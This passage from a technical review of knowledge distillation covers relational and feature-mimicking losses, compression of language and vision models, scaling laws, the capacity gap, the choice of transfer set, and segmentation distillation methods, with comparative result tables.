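$$\psi_A(t_i, t_j, t_k) = \left\langle \frac{t_i - t_j}{\|t_i - t_j\|},\ \frac{t_k - t_j}{\|t_k - t_j\|} \right\rangle$$

These losses don't change when the whole set of features is shifted, scaled or rotated. They also need no regressor, because the distance between two scans is a single number whether it is computed from 16 features or 512.

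Relations suit image retrieval, where a network has to place similar pictures close together. On a set of car photographs, the teacher's nearest match was correct for 77.17% of queries. A smaller student trained only on the teacher's distances and angles, without labels, reached 82.50%. A student with the teacher's architecture reached 85.65%, so the relational loss evidently suited the task better than the loss used to train the teacher. However, a student trained on cars did much worse than its teacher on other kinds of images.

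Relations were less useful for classification. On CIFAR-100, the student scored 71.26% with labels alone, 72.97% with relations added, 74.26% with soft targets, and 74.66% with both relations and soft targets.

Matching relations alone may not be enough. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) damaged a language model and then trained it until its features had almost the same arrangement as the original's, with a similarity score of about 0.99 out of 1. Yet the model almost never predicted the same next word as the original. Training it to match the original's output probabilities instead restored agreement to 98%. The later layers need features in particular coordinates, which the similarity score does not measure. This is less of a problem when the classifier is also being trained on labels or soft targets.

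### The last layer before the classifier

Wang, Ge and Wu (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features*, had the student copy only the final features, from which the classifier computes the logits. They inserted a linear layer, with weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, between the student's features $f$ and its classifier, with weights $W_2$ and biases $b_2$. The linear layer converts the student's features to the teacher's size and can rotate them into the teacher's coordinates. Because nothing nonlinear separates the two layers, they merge into one after training:

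$$W_2^{\top}(W_1^{\top} f + b_1) + b_2 = (W_1 W_2)^{\top} f + (W_2^{\top} b_1 + b_2)$$

The finished student is therefore no larger than before. The method ignores earlier layers, so the two networks can compute their final features in quite different ways.

The researchers also let the student's feature vectors differ in length from the teacher's. Doubling a feature vector doubles the logits, apart from the biases, which makes the network more confident but has little effect on which class scores highest. They therefore added a loss that depends mainly on direction. It divides the feature space with 2,048 random planes and trains the student's features to fall on the same side of each plane as the teacher's. If the planes pass through the origin, two vectors 30 degrees apart fall on opposite sides of about a sixth of them.

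With ResNet-50 as teacher and MobileNetV2 as student, the two networks' features started out at right angles on average. Minimizing the squared distance between them reduced the angle to 33 degrees and raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.4% to 65.7%. Adding the direction loss reduced the angle only to 31 degrees but raised accuracy to 69.0%, compared with 67.4% for soft targets. Letting the student's features differ in length from the teacher's evidently helped more than the small change in angle.

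### Different designs, different classes, no labels

ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 are a hard pair for feature mimicking because their designs differ and their middle layers don't correspond. On this pair, squared distance alone did worse than soft targets. Wang and colleagues combined both losses on the final features and beat soft targets on five of six such pairs. Feature mimicking can therefore still work between networks with different designs, but the choice of layer and loss matters more.

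Suppose the hospitals' teacher distinguishes three diagnoses and the clinics need five. The student can't match its five logits one-to-one with the teacher's three, and Mansourian and colleagues list this dependence on predefined classes as a limitation of logit distillation. The number of features doesn't depend on the number of classes, so the student can copy the teacher's features and learn a new five-class layer from labelled scans. This works only as far as the features separate the new diagnoses. Training on three classes doesn't require the teacher to preserve distinctions within each class, and it may lose them, as Müller's label-smoothed teacher lost the differences between images of the digit 2.

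A teacher may also have no classifier, and therefore no soft targets. This is the case in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images, for instance by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar features. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-level Knowledge Distillation via Knowledge Alignment and Correlation*, trained students of such teachers by combining squared distance on the final features with a relational loss. The relational loss applies a softmax to each image's similarities to the other images in the batch, which gives a probability distribution over those images instead of over classes. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution by minimising the KL divergence between the two. The student gains useful features this way, but it still needs some labelled scans before it can identify a disease.

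### Features against well-tuned logits

Ding and colleagues also reported large gains over soft targets with ordinary, labelled teachers. But they took their soft-target results from an earlier paper, and the same figures appear in Wang's comparison, so apparently neither group tuned its baseline.

Balachandran and Prashant made a stricter comparison on CIFAR-100. They trained each student with labels and soft targets, and then again from the same random weights with a feature loss added. The table shows one set of runs with a ResNet-50 teacher that scored 78.54%:

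| Training | Small ResNet | MobileNetV2 | Larger ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 69.84% | 73.25% | 75.54% |
| Soft targets | 70.29% | 75.47% | 76.63% |
| Soft targets and attention transfer | 69.95% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
| Soft targets and FitNets loss | 69.34% | 75.19% | 75.17% |

Over repeated runs, the FitNets loss lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons. Attention transfer lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 0.25 points on average and raised MobileNetV2's by 0.62. As intended, the attention loss brought the student's attention maps closer to the teacher's on all 2,025 images checked, but closer maps didn't reliably improve classification. For the smallest ResNet, attention transfer was roughly neutral at a low loss weight and lowered accuracy by almost seven points at a very high one.

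These results don't refute the original FitNets method, because Balachandran and Prashant trained on hints and soft targets together, whereas Romero's group trained on the hints first. Residual networks also had less to gain from hints, because they train well without them.

In *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation*, Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the body of the student only on the teacher's features and used labels only for the classifier on top. Accuracy was up to 15% higher than with standard methods, including soft targets and combinations of soft-target and feature losses. Students failed to learn in 6 of 12 cases when the features came from the usual layers, at the end of each block. The researchers instead chose layers by scoring how well each one separated the classes, how much variation it kept within them, and how large its activations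 were relative to the information they held. Relative gains were smaller for vision transformers, whose final layers scored well on this measure, so soft targets already worked better there.

Part of the advantage may come from weak baselines. Cooper and colleagues report a best accuracy of 73.36% for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. In Balachandran and Prashant's experiments, a version adapted to small images reached 73.25% without a teacher and 75.47% with soft targets, though the unadapted version scored 68.72%. The teachers and training schedules also differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

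Both studies show that adding a FitNets-style loss to a logit loss can be worse than using one of them alone, which suggests that the two losses pull the student's weights in different directions.

Features may still help a student match the teacher's confidence. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) tuned both methods on separate validation data and ran them five times on CIFAR-10. For every pair of networks, the students trained on features had probabilities closer to the teacher's at $T=1$.

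For ordinary classification, well-tuned soft targets are the sensible starting point, and a feature loss is worth adding only if it improves the student enough to justify the extra computation. *Local Dense Logit Relations for Enhanced Knowledge Distillation* (2025) attributes a shift in research towards logits to the heavy computing and memory demands of feature methods. Feature losses are easier to justify when the teacher has no usable logits, or when position matters, as in segmentation, which has its own losses for individual pixels.

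### The access that feature mimicking needs

Whoever trains the student needs the teacher's activations for the same inputs the student sees. The teacher's features for one set of scans can't be compared with the student's features for another. Relational distillation also requires running the same group of examples through both networks. If training crops or flips an image at random, the teacher must process the same altered version.

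One can run the teacher in advance and store its activations, but they take up a lot of space. The teacher layer that Balachandran and Prashant used for hints produces 131,072 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 need about 26 gigabytes, compared with 20 megabytes for the logits.

A server that holds the hospitals' shared network can compute all its activations, but it has no scans to run through the network. If each hospital keeps its own network and sends the server the activations, it reveals much more about each scan than a diagnosis would, possibly enough for someone to reconstruct the scan.

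A hospital could also keep its network behind an interface that returns only predictions. If the interface returned full probabilities, a student could still be trained on soft targets at any temperature, because the logarithms of the probabilities give the logits up to an additive constant that doesn't affect the softmax. But feature mimicking would require the teacher's 2,048 features, which can't be recovered from the probabilities because many different sets of features produce the same 100 logits.

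## What compression by distillation gains and loses

A student uses less memory and computation than its teacher but is usually somewhat less accurate. The developer also has to run the teacher on the whole transfer set and train the student.

By 2023, distillation could compress a network with very little loss of accuracy. *DINOv2* (2023) describes a family of self-supervised image networks from Meta. One with about 300 million parameters scored 84.5% on ImageNet when trained from scratch and 86.3% when distilled from a teacher with about 1.1 billion parameters, which itself scored 86.5%. On harder tests that include sketches, distillation closed only two-thirds of the gap between the network trained from scratch and the teacher.

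The successor, *DINOv3* (2025), distilled a teacher with 7 billion parameters into students with 21 million to 800 million. Running the teacher takes a lot of computation, so Meta trained several students at once and shared the teacher's outputs among them. The smallest student learned from the same image collection as the teacher, according to *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026).

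### Matching the next token

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for any piece of text it gives each token a probability of coming next. Every position in a text is therefore a training example with its own soft targets. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

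where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) describes using distillation to make three small models from Apertus 8B, an openly documented language model. The researchers ran the teacher once over 1.7 trillion tokens from the last phase of its training data. At each position they stored only the 256 largest of about 131,000 probabilities, and the compressed files still filled about 1.5 petabytes. The students' training gave 90% of the weight to matching the teacher's probabilities and 10% to predicting the actual next token.

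| Model | Memory for 16-bit weights | Computation per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B (teacher) | 18.2 GB | 100% | 64.96% |
| 4B student | 9.2 GB | 47% | 61.53% |
| 1.5B student | 4.0 GB | 19% | 56.66% |
| 0.5B student | 0.8 GB | 5% | 51.79% |

Guessing would give about 39% on these six tests, so the smallest student keeps half of the teacher's lead over guessing with a twentieth of the computation. The loss varies by test. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the student's accuracy is 45.0% and the teacher's is 71.7%.

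Running the teacher and training all three students took about 12% of the computation that had gone into training the teacher. SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from another developer, scores 58.0%, slightly more than the 1.5B student, but took seven times as much computation to train. Counting all the computation used to run the teacher as part of the student's training lowers the ratio to about two and a half. The two models learned from different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

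Panferov and colleagues then quantised the models and used a short round of distillation from the 8B model to recover lost accuracy. The quantised chat models had 90% to 104% of their original accuracy. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 also cuts their memory to roughly a quarter, so quantisation and distillation work well together.

### Text from the teacher, text from the student

Many companies sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. A student can still train on the teacher's answers to a set of prompts, as if they were ordinary training text, but each token is then a plain label, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

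A student that only ever trains on finished text gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. One wrong step in a calculation can lead it to a point that no teacher-written answer would reach. On-policy distillation, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, therefore has the student write the answer and the teacher provide guidance along the way. For a prompt $x$ and a student's answer $y$, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as

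$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim p_S}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Reversing the KL divergence puts the student's probabilities first, which matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two words a probability of 0.49 each and a nonsensical third word 0.02. One student gives each word a third. Another gives the first word 0.96 and the others 0.02 each. With the teacher's probabilities first, the student that spreads its probability evenly has the lower loss, 0.32 compared with 1.24. With the order reversed, the student that favors one word has the lower loss, 0.58 compared with 0.68. The reversed loss puts a small penalty on missing a good alternative and a large one on favoring words to which the teacher gives low probability, which suits a small model that has to write coherent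 text.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on teacher outputs, which solved 55.0% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, excluding the teacher's training. The report also credits distillation with widening the range of problems the model can solve at all, but on that competition the gain was one problem out of 30, with 64 attempts at each.

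Alibaba used the same sequence for its vision-language models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the small models first learned from responses written by the teacher, then from the teacher's probabilities for responses they generated themselves. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moved on-policy distillation to an earlier stage of training, using passages from the pretraining corpus as prompts.

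| Method | Text needed in advance | Needed from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token matching | Large body of text | Probabilities, which can be stored |
| Teacher-written text | Prompts | Written answers |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts | Probabilities for each new student answer |

On-policy distillation needs little text but constant access to the teacher, because the student's answers change as it learns. If the teacher returns only text, the feedback has to come from comparing the teacher's answers with the student's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines this case.

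Prompts can be private too, since a model that drafts radiology reports would need prompts that resemble real cases. Teacher-written text can also pass on passages that the teacher memorised, as Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. From the results they fitted a formula for the student's loss on new text:

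$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student learns from. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The formula matched the experiments to within about 1%.

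Everything after $L_T$ measures how far the student falls short of the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. A better teacher therefore lowers $L_T$ but raises the second term, and past some point the increase is larger than the decrease.

Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and when the student's budget of text or computation stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough text, ordinary training always matched distillation. For a developer who wants a single model and has no teacher, ordinary training is more efficient.

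The computation the teacher requires explains the second condition. Training a network on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, but running Apertus 8B over the transfer set still took more than training the 1.5B student on it. The project made sense partly because that computation served three students. The hospitals' server has an advantage because the federation has already trained its teacher. The thresholds come from English web text and don't apply to scans.

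### Stronger teachers, worse students

Researchers call it the capacity gap when a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, showed it on ImageNet with ResNet18, a small network, as the student. In the last column, they switched off the distillation loss partway through training and finished on labels alone:

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error, distillation stopped early |
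|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

Stopping distillation early made it worthwhile, but the most accurate teacher still produced the least accurate student. Distilling first into a medium-sized network didn't help, but stopping the teacher's own training early did. A ResNet50 teacher stopped after 35 passes through the data was less accurate than a fully trained one, yet its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%.

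Cho and Hariharan's measurements only partly support their conclusion that small students lack the capacity to imitate large teachers. On CIFAR-10, one small student disagreed with a medium teacher on 6.3% of test images and with a large teacher on 7.0%, but it disagreed with each on 1.7% of training images. The student could fit the large teacher's answers as well as the medium teacher's, but it was worse at extending them to new images.

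Some of the gap may also come from short training. In *Implicit Neural Representation Facilitates Unified Universal Vision Encoding* (2026), a large DINOv3 teacher gave worse results than a smaller one early in training but better results later, after up to 40 passes through the data for classification.

The effect also appears in language models. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. Among the teachers trained longest, one the same size as the student improved the student's accuracy on later tests by a relative 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters and 2.8% for one with 8 billion. Even a teacher smaller and less trained than the student added 1.3%, as long as its probabilities had a low weight in the loss. These gains are small, since 4.3% of the student's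 original 40.1% accuracy is less than two percentage points.

### Accuracy without agreement

A student with the same design as its teacher can still fail to copy it perfectly, so limited capacity is not the only obstacle. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* tested this with ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-100. The student chose the same class as the teacher for only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and for 83% after 5,000.

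The student would have matched the teacher's predictions perfectly if it had the teacher's weights, but training didn't find them. When the student started a quarter of the way from random weights to the teacher's, agreement stayed low. When it started three-eighths of the way, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The obstacle was therefore the search for good weights, so if a server trains a student from random weights, some of its predictions will probably differ from the teacher's.

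How much a student's agreement with its teacher matters depends on the purpose. Agreement is linked to accuracy gains in image networks, but the link is much less clear in language models, where *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation. But a clinic that relies on safety tests of the teacher would need a student that agrees with the teacher as well as being accurate.

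Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, showed that long training can close most of the gap in accuracy. Their teacher scored 83.0% on ImageNet and took about ten times as much computation to run as the student, a ResNet-50. They gave both networks exactly the same randomly cropped image each time, and in the best version blended pairs of images to create new inputs. The columns give the number of passes through the data:

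| Training | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| Stored teacher outputs | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
| Same crops for both | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
| Same crops, blended images | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

The student eventually overfitted when trained on labels or stored teacher outputs, but it kept improving when it and the teacher received the same fresh inputs. This held even on a set of 1,020 flower photographs, where the student reached 96.9% accuracy after a million passes through the data, compared with the teacher's 97.8%.

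This recipe addresses the worry about the student's accuracy, but not the one about its agreement with the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* also tested identical inputs, blended images and longer training, and a student trained on the average of five networks still matched their combined choice on at most 86% of test images. The recipe also takes a lot of computation, because the teacher has to process about 12 billion altered images during 9,600 passes through the data. Whoever trains the student needs access to both the teacher and the images throughout.

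Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that their result, in which ordinary training outperforms distillation given enough data, seems to contradict this one. The results probably differ because they mostly used fresh text, which gives ordinary training little opportunity to overfit. The image networks saw the same labelled pictures repeatedly, and ordinary training overfits under those conditions.

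### How much the transfer set matters

All the successes so far used the teacher's own training data or something very close to it. To compare that data with new data from the same source, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* split CIFAR-100 in half and trained teachers on one half. Students distilled on that half were more accurate than students distilled on the other, but agreed less with the teacher. Using both halves worked best, with agreement of about 85%. Reusing the teacher's training data has an advantage as well as the handicap Ba and Caruana saw in it, probably because the teacher has learned the right answers for those images and makes mistakes on new ones.

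Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, went further and distilled the same teachers with many different image collections, using no more than 50,000 images from any substitute. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet18 student on the teacher's task. "Related" and "other" refer to ImageNet classes that do or don't overlap with the teacher's:

| Teacher's task | Teacher | Own training images | Related ImageNet | Other ImageNet | Food photographs | Worst real set |
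|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.48% | 95.98% | 94.80% | 94.69% | 93.24% | 11.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.45% | 78.35% | – | 76.66% | 71.45% | 23.01% |
| Pet breeds | 91.39% | 86.80% | 90.65% | 85.01% | 60.92% | 6.49% |
| Aircraft models | 91.27% | 89.62% | 71.98% | 83.91% | 70.54% | 7.17% |
| Satellite images | 97.80% | 98.60% | – | 98.55% | 97.55% | 59.00% |

A student can learn to recognise CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles from pictures of food and lose less than three points of accuracy, but it loses 26 points when it learns pet breeds from the same pictures. Diagnoses are probably more like pet breeds than CIFAR-10 classes because they often differ in small details, but none of these teachers classified medical images.

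The number of images explains some odd results in the table. Related ImageNet images worked better than the pet teacher's own training set because there were 50,000 of them and only about 3,600 originals. For aircraft, the related set had just 3,900 images and did worse than 50,000 unrelated ones.

The variety of the substitute images also matters. Frank and Davis measured how evenly the teacher's predictions were spread over its classes, on a scale from 0, where the teacher assigns every image to the same class, to 1, where the spread is perfectly even. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, the best substitute set scored 0.994 and the worst, photographs of aircraft, scored 0.116. When they slightly altered the aircraft photographs to move them towards and across the teacher's class boundaries, the student's accuracy rose from 11% to 88%. A server could measure this spread on public images without seeing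 any scans.

An even spread isn't sufficient, though. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) found that balanced sets still gave very different results, and that those closer to the original training data did better. Beyer and colleagues reached about 30% accuracy on pet breeds when distilling with food photographs, half of what Frank and Davis achieved. Frank and Davis chose their substitute images to balance the teacher's predictions, which may account for part of the difference.

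The choice of images matters even more with a stronger teacher. Frank and Davis replaced the pet teacher with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network that scored 94.03%. The student's accuracy hardly changed with the original pet photographs (86.15%), but fell from 60.92% to 38.13% with food photographs.

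## Distillation for segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. A classifier might give a chest scan the single label "malignant growth", but a segmentation network marks which pixels belong to the growth, so a doctor can measure it or plan treatment. In a three-dimensional scan, the network labels voxels, the equivalent of pixels in a volume. For each pixel or voxel, it outputs one logit per class. For a street photograph with two million pixels and 19 possible classes, that is about 40 million logits.

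### Scoring an outline

Suppose a tiny image has 100 pixels, and 10 of them show a growth. A network marks 8 pixels as growth, of which 6 are correct. It has labelled 94 of the 100 pixels correctly, but a network that marked nothing would get 90. Researchers therefore score the overlap between the predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$. The two usual scores are intersection over union (IoU) and Dice:

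$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6}{12} = 0.50 \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|} = \frac{12}{18} = 0.67$$

A network that marks nothing gets 0 on both IoU and Dice. Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial. Mean IoU averages IoU over the classes, counting each class equally however few pixels it has. Here the background has an IoU of 88/94, or 0.94, and the mean is 0.72. Work on street scenes mostly uses mean IoU, and medical work mostly uses Dice.

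### One pixel at a time

The simplest way to distil a segmentation network is to treat every position as a separate classification and average the soft-target loss over all $N$ positions:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{T^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\big(p^t_i\,\|\,p^s_i\big)$$

Here $p^t_i$ and $p^s_i$ are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities at position $i$. (Some papers put the student's probabilities first.) The sum does not depend on how the errors are arranged. Six equally wrong pixels add the same amount to the loss whether they are scattered along the edge of a growth or form a hole in its middle. Mansourian, Ahmadi and Kasaei (2023) argue in *AICSD* that matching positions separately can therefore miss the relationships between pixels, and can lower accuracy when the teacher's activations are noisy.

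Shan (2019), in *Distilling Pixel-Wise Feature Similarities for Semantic Segmentation*, found that pixel-wise soft targets, the simple method, help only slightly. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, a ResNet-18 student had a mean IoU of 67.24% and its ResNet-101 teacher 73.41%. Pixel-wise soft targets raised the student's score by 0.52 points, FitNets-style hints by 0.66 and attention transfer by 0.68. Copying the similarities between the teacher's features at different positions raised it by 2.35.

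Missing structure is only part of the explanation, because the student already gets most pixels right. Shan weighted each pixel's soft loss by how much more probability the teacher gave the correct class than the student did, with a weight of zero where the teacher gave less. This raised the gain from 0.52 to 1.41 points without using relations between pixels, though it requires each pixel's correct label.

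### Structured distillation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation*, kept the pixel-wise loss and added two terms. The pair-wise term compares the features $f_i$ and $f_j$ at every pair of positions in an image:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{f_i \cdot f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|} \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(a^s_{ij} - a^t_{ij}\big)^2$$

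The similarity $a_{ij}$ is 1 when the two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a good network, two positions inside a growth have similar features, while a position inside and one outside do not. Relational distillation does the same with whole images, and neither method needs a regressor for the student. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is nearly 17 million for a feature map of 64 by 64 (4,096) positions.

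The holistic term uses a third network, the discriminator $D$, which takes an image $I$ together with a segmentation map and outputs one score. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Intra-class Feature Variation Distillation for Semantic Segmentation*, write its loss as

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[D(z^s \mid I)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(z^t \mid I)\big]$$

where $z^s$ and $z^t$ are the student's and teacher's maps. Lowering this loss gives the teacher's maps high scores and the student's maps low ones. Training then holds the discriminator fixed and changes the student's weights to raise the score of its maps, and the two steps alternate. Because the discriminator processes the whole map with the image, its score can reflect faults that no single pixel or pair reveals, such as a car with an impossible shape. The complete loss is

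$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{pixel}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{pair}} - \lambda_3\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(z^s \mid I)\big]$$

After training, the developer discards the discriminator, so the student is no larger than before.

### Class prototypes and channels

Wang and Zhou's group replaced the millions of pairs with one comparison per pixel. They averaged the features of all pixels in an image that share a label, which gives a prototype for each class, and then measured how similar each pixel's features are to the prototype of its own class:

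$$M(i) = \cos\Big(f_i,\ \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} f_j\Big) \qquad L_{\text{proto}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(M^s(i) - M^t(i)\big)^2$$

$S_i$ is the set of pixels with the same label as pixel $i$. For a growth, $M$ might be 0.95 at the centre and 0.6 at a blurred edge, and the student learns to reproduce that pattern. The method needs a label map to determine which pixels to average.

Channel-wise distillation, which Shu (2021) introduced in *Channel-Wise Knowledge Distillation for Dense Prediction*, turns the softmax around. Instead of comparing the classes at one position, it compares the positions within one channel $c$:

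$$\phi_{c,i} = \frac{e^{y_{c,i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_{c,j}/T}} \qquad L_{\text{channel}} = \frac{T^2}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i} \phi^t_{c,i}\,\log\frac{\phi^t_{c,i}}{\phi^s_{c,i}}$$

Here $y_{c,i}$ is an activation or logit and $C$ is the number of channels. When the channels are logits, each belongs to one class, and $\phi$ describes where in the image that class is most likely to be. If the "malignant" logits at four positions are 4, 2, 0 and 0, then at $T=4$ the distribution is 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16. Positions where the teacher's $\phi$ is close to zero barely affect the loss, so training focuses more on the object than on the background. Shu suggests that this is why the method works. *CSCWD* (2026) applies the same formula to small networks that detect tiny objects.

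The channel-wise loss cannot fully replace labels or ordinary soft targets, because some other loss has to set the balance between classes. Adding 10 to one class's logits at every position leaves $\phi$ unchanged, but it could make that class the prediction everywhere.

### The Cityscapes comparison

Cityscapes is a collection of 5,000 finely labelled street photographs, of which 500 are for validation. The usual test pairs a ResNet-101 teacher, with 70 million parameters, and a ResNet-18 student, with 13 million and less than a quarter of the computation. Ding and colleagues compared three distillation methods on this pair, including their own multi-level combination of feature and relational losses, applied here to positions instead of whole images:

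| Network | Mean IoU | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.56% | – |
| Student, labels only | 69.10% | – |
| Structured distillation | 72.70% | 38% |
| Class prototypes | 74.54% | 58% |
| Multi-level | 75.73% | 70% |

The rows combine several losses, so they can't be used to rank the individual ideas. The prototype method, for example, also includes the pixel-wise and holistic losses. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, the pixel-wise loss alone gave 70.51%, adding the holistic loss, which uses a discriminator, raised this to 72.47%, and adding prototypes raised it to 74.54%. Structured distillation adds a pair-wise loss to the same first two. Comparing its result with the 72.47% suggests that the pair-wise loss contributed only about 0.2 points, though the two figures come from different papers.

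Shu tested each loss separately on the same pair of networks, always with labels, and averaged three runs:

| Loss added to labels | Applied to features | Applied to logits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise | 70.02% | 71.74% |
| Pair-wise | 71.23% | 71.41% |
| Class prototypes | 71.35% | 70.66% |
| Holistic | – | 72.13% |
| Attention transfer | 72.37% | 72.32% |
| Channel-wise | 74.27% | 74.87% |

On logits, the pixel-wise loss scored higher than the pair-wise and prototype losses. It also scored 1.2 points higher here than in Wang and Zhou's experiments, which is more than the difference between any two of those three losses here. Only the channel-wise loss had a clearly different score from the others, and its inventor ran the comparison.

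### Plain losses with longer training

A newer benchmark casts doubt on whether segmentation needs special losses. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Canonical Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation*, Ali, Laube and colleagues (2026) pointed out that researchers usually train each method for the same number of steps, although a step can take three times as long with an elaborate loss. CIRKD, which compares pixels across images, reached 73.5% in 30.2 GPU-hours, while a FitNets-style feature loss reached 73.7% in 9.2 GPU-hours.

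They then trained the ResNet-18 student for much longer, with stronger image distortions to prevent overfitting. The teacher scored 79.8%:

| Training | Best mean IoU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 76.3% | 67 |
| Labels and CIRKD | 77.0% | 44 |
| Labels and soft targets | 77.7% | 89 |
| Soft targets only | 78.1% | 160 |
| Labels and features | 79.0% | 55 |

Trained on labels alone, the student now scores higher than any student in the earlier comparison. Much of the apparent gain from the specialised losses could therefore have come from better ordinary training. The researchers tuned every method on the same 500 images they used to report results, which inflates all the scores.

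Structure still has some value on ADE20K, a harder collection with 150 classes, where CIRKD reached 40.7% and soft targets 39.4%. But the plain feature loss did better than both, with 41.1%, and took 157 GPU-hours to CIRKD's 260. Ali and colleagues suggest that a segmented image already supervises the student very densely, with over half a million predictions, so extra terms add little. They also suggest that the final logits lose some of the spatial detail in the features, which would explain why feature mimicking does better here than in classification. High temperatures also blur this detail, and the best temperatures were between 1 and 4.

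The benefit of the feature loss may, however, depend on the student sharing its teacher's general design, as all these students did. The researchers also added 20,000 street photographs without using their labels. Soft targets alone then brought the student to 79.0%, but the extra images did not improve results with the feature loss. For a server with public, unlabelled images, soft targets alone may therefore be the most useful option.

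### Students of large segmentation models

Since 2023, many teachers have been foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data. The best known is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user indicates with a click or a box. Most of its parameters are in the encoder, which turns an image into features. MobileSAM replaced this 632-million-parameter encoder with a student of 9.8 million, according to *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring*. EfficientViT-SAM processed up to 48.9 times as many images per second as SAM and matched its accuracy on new kinds of images.

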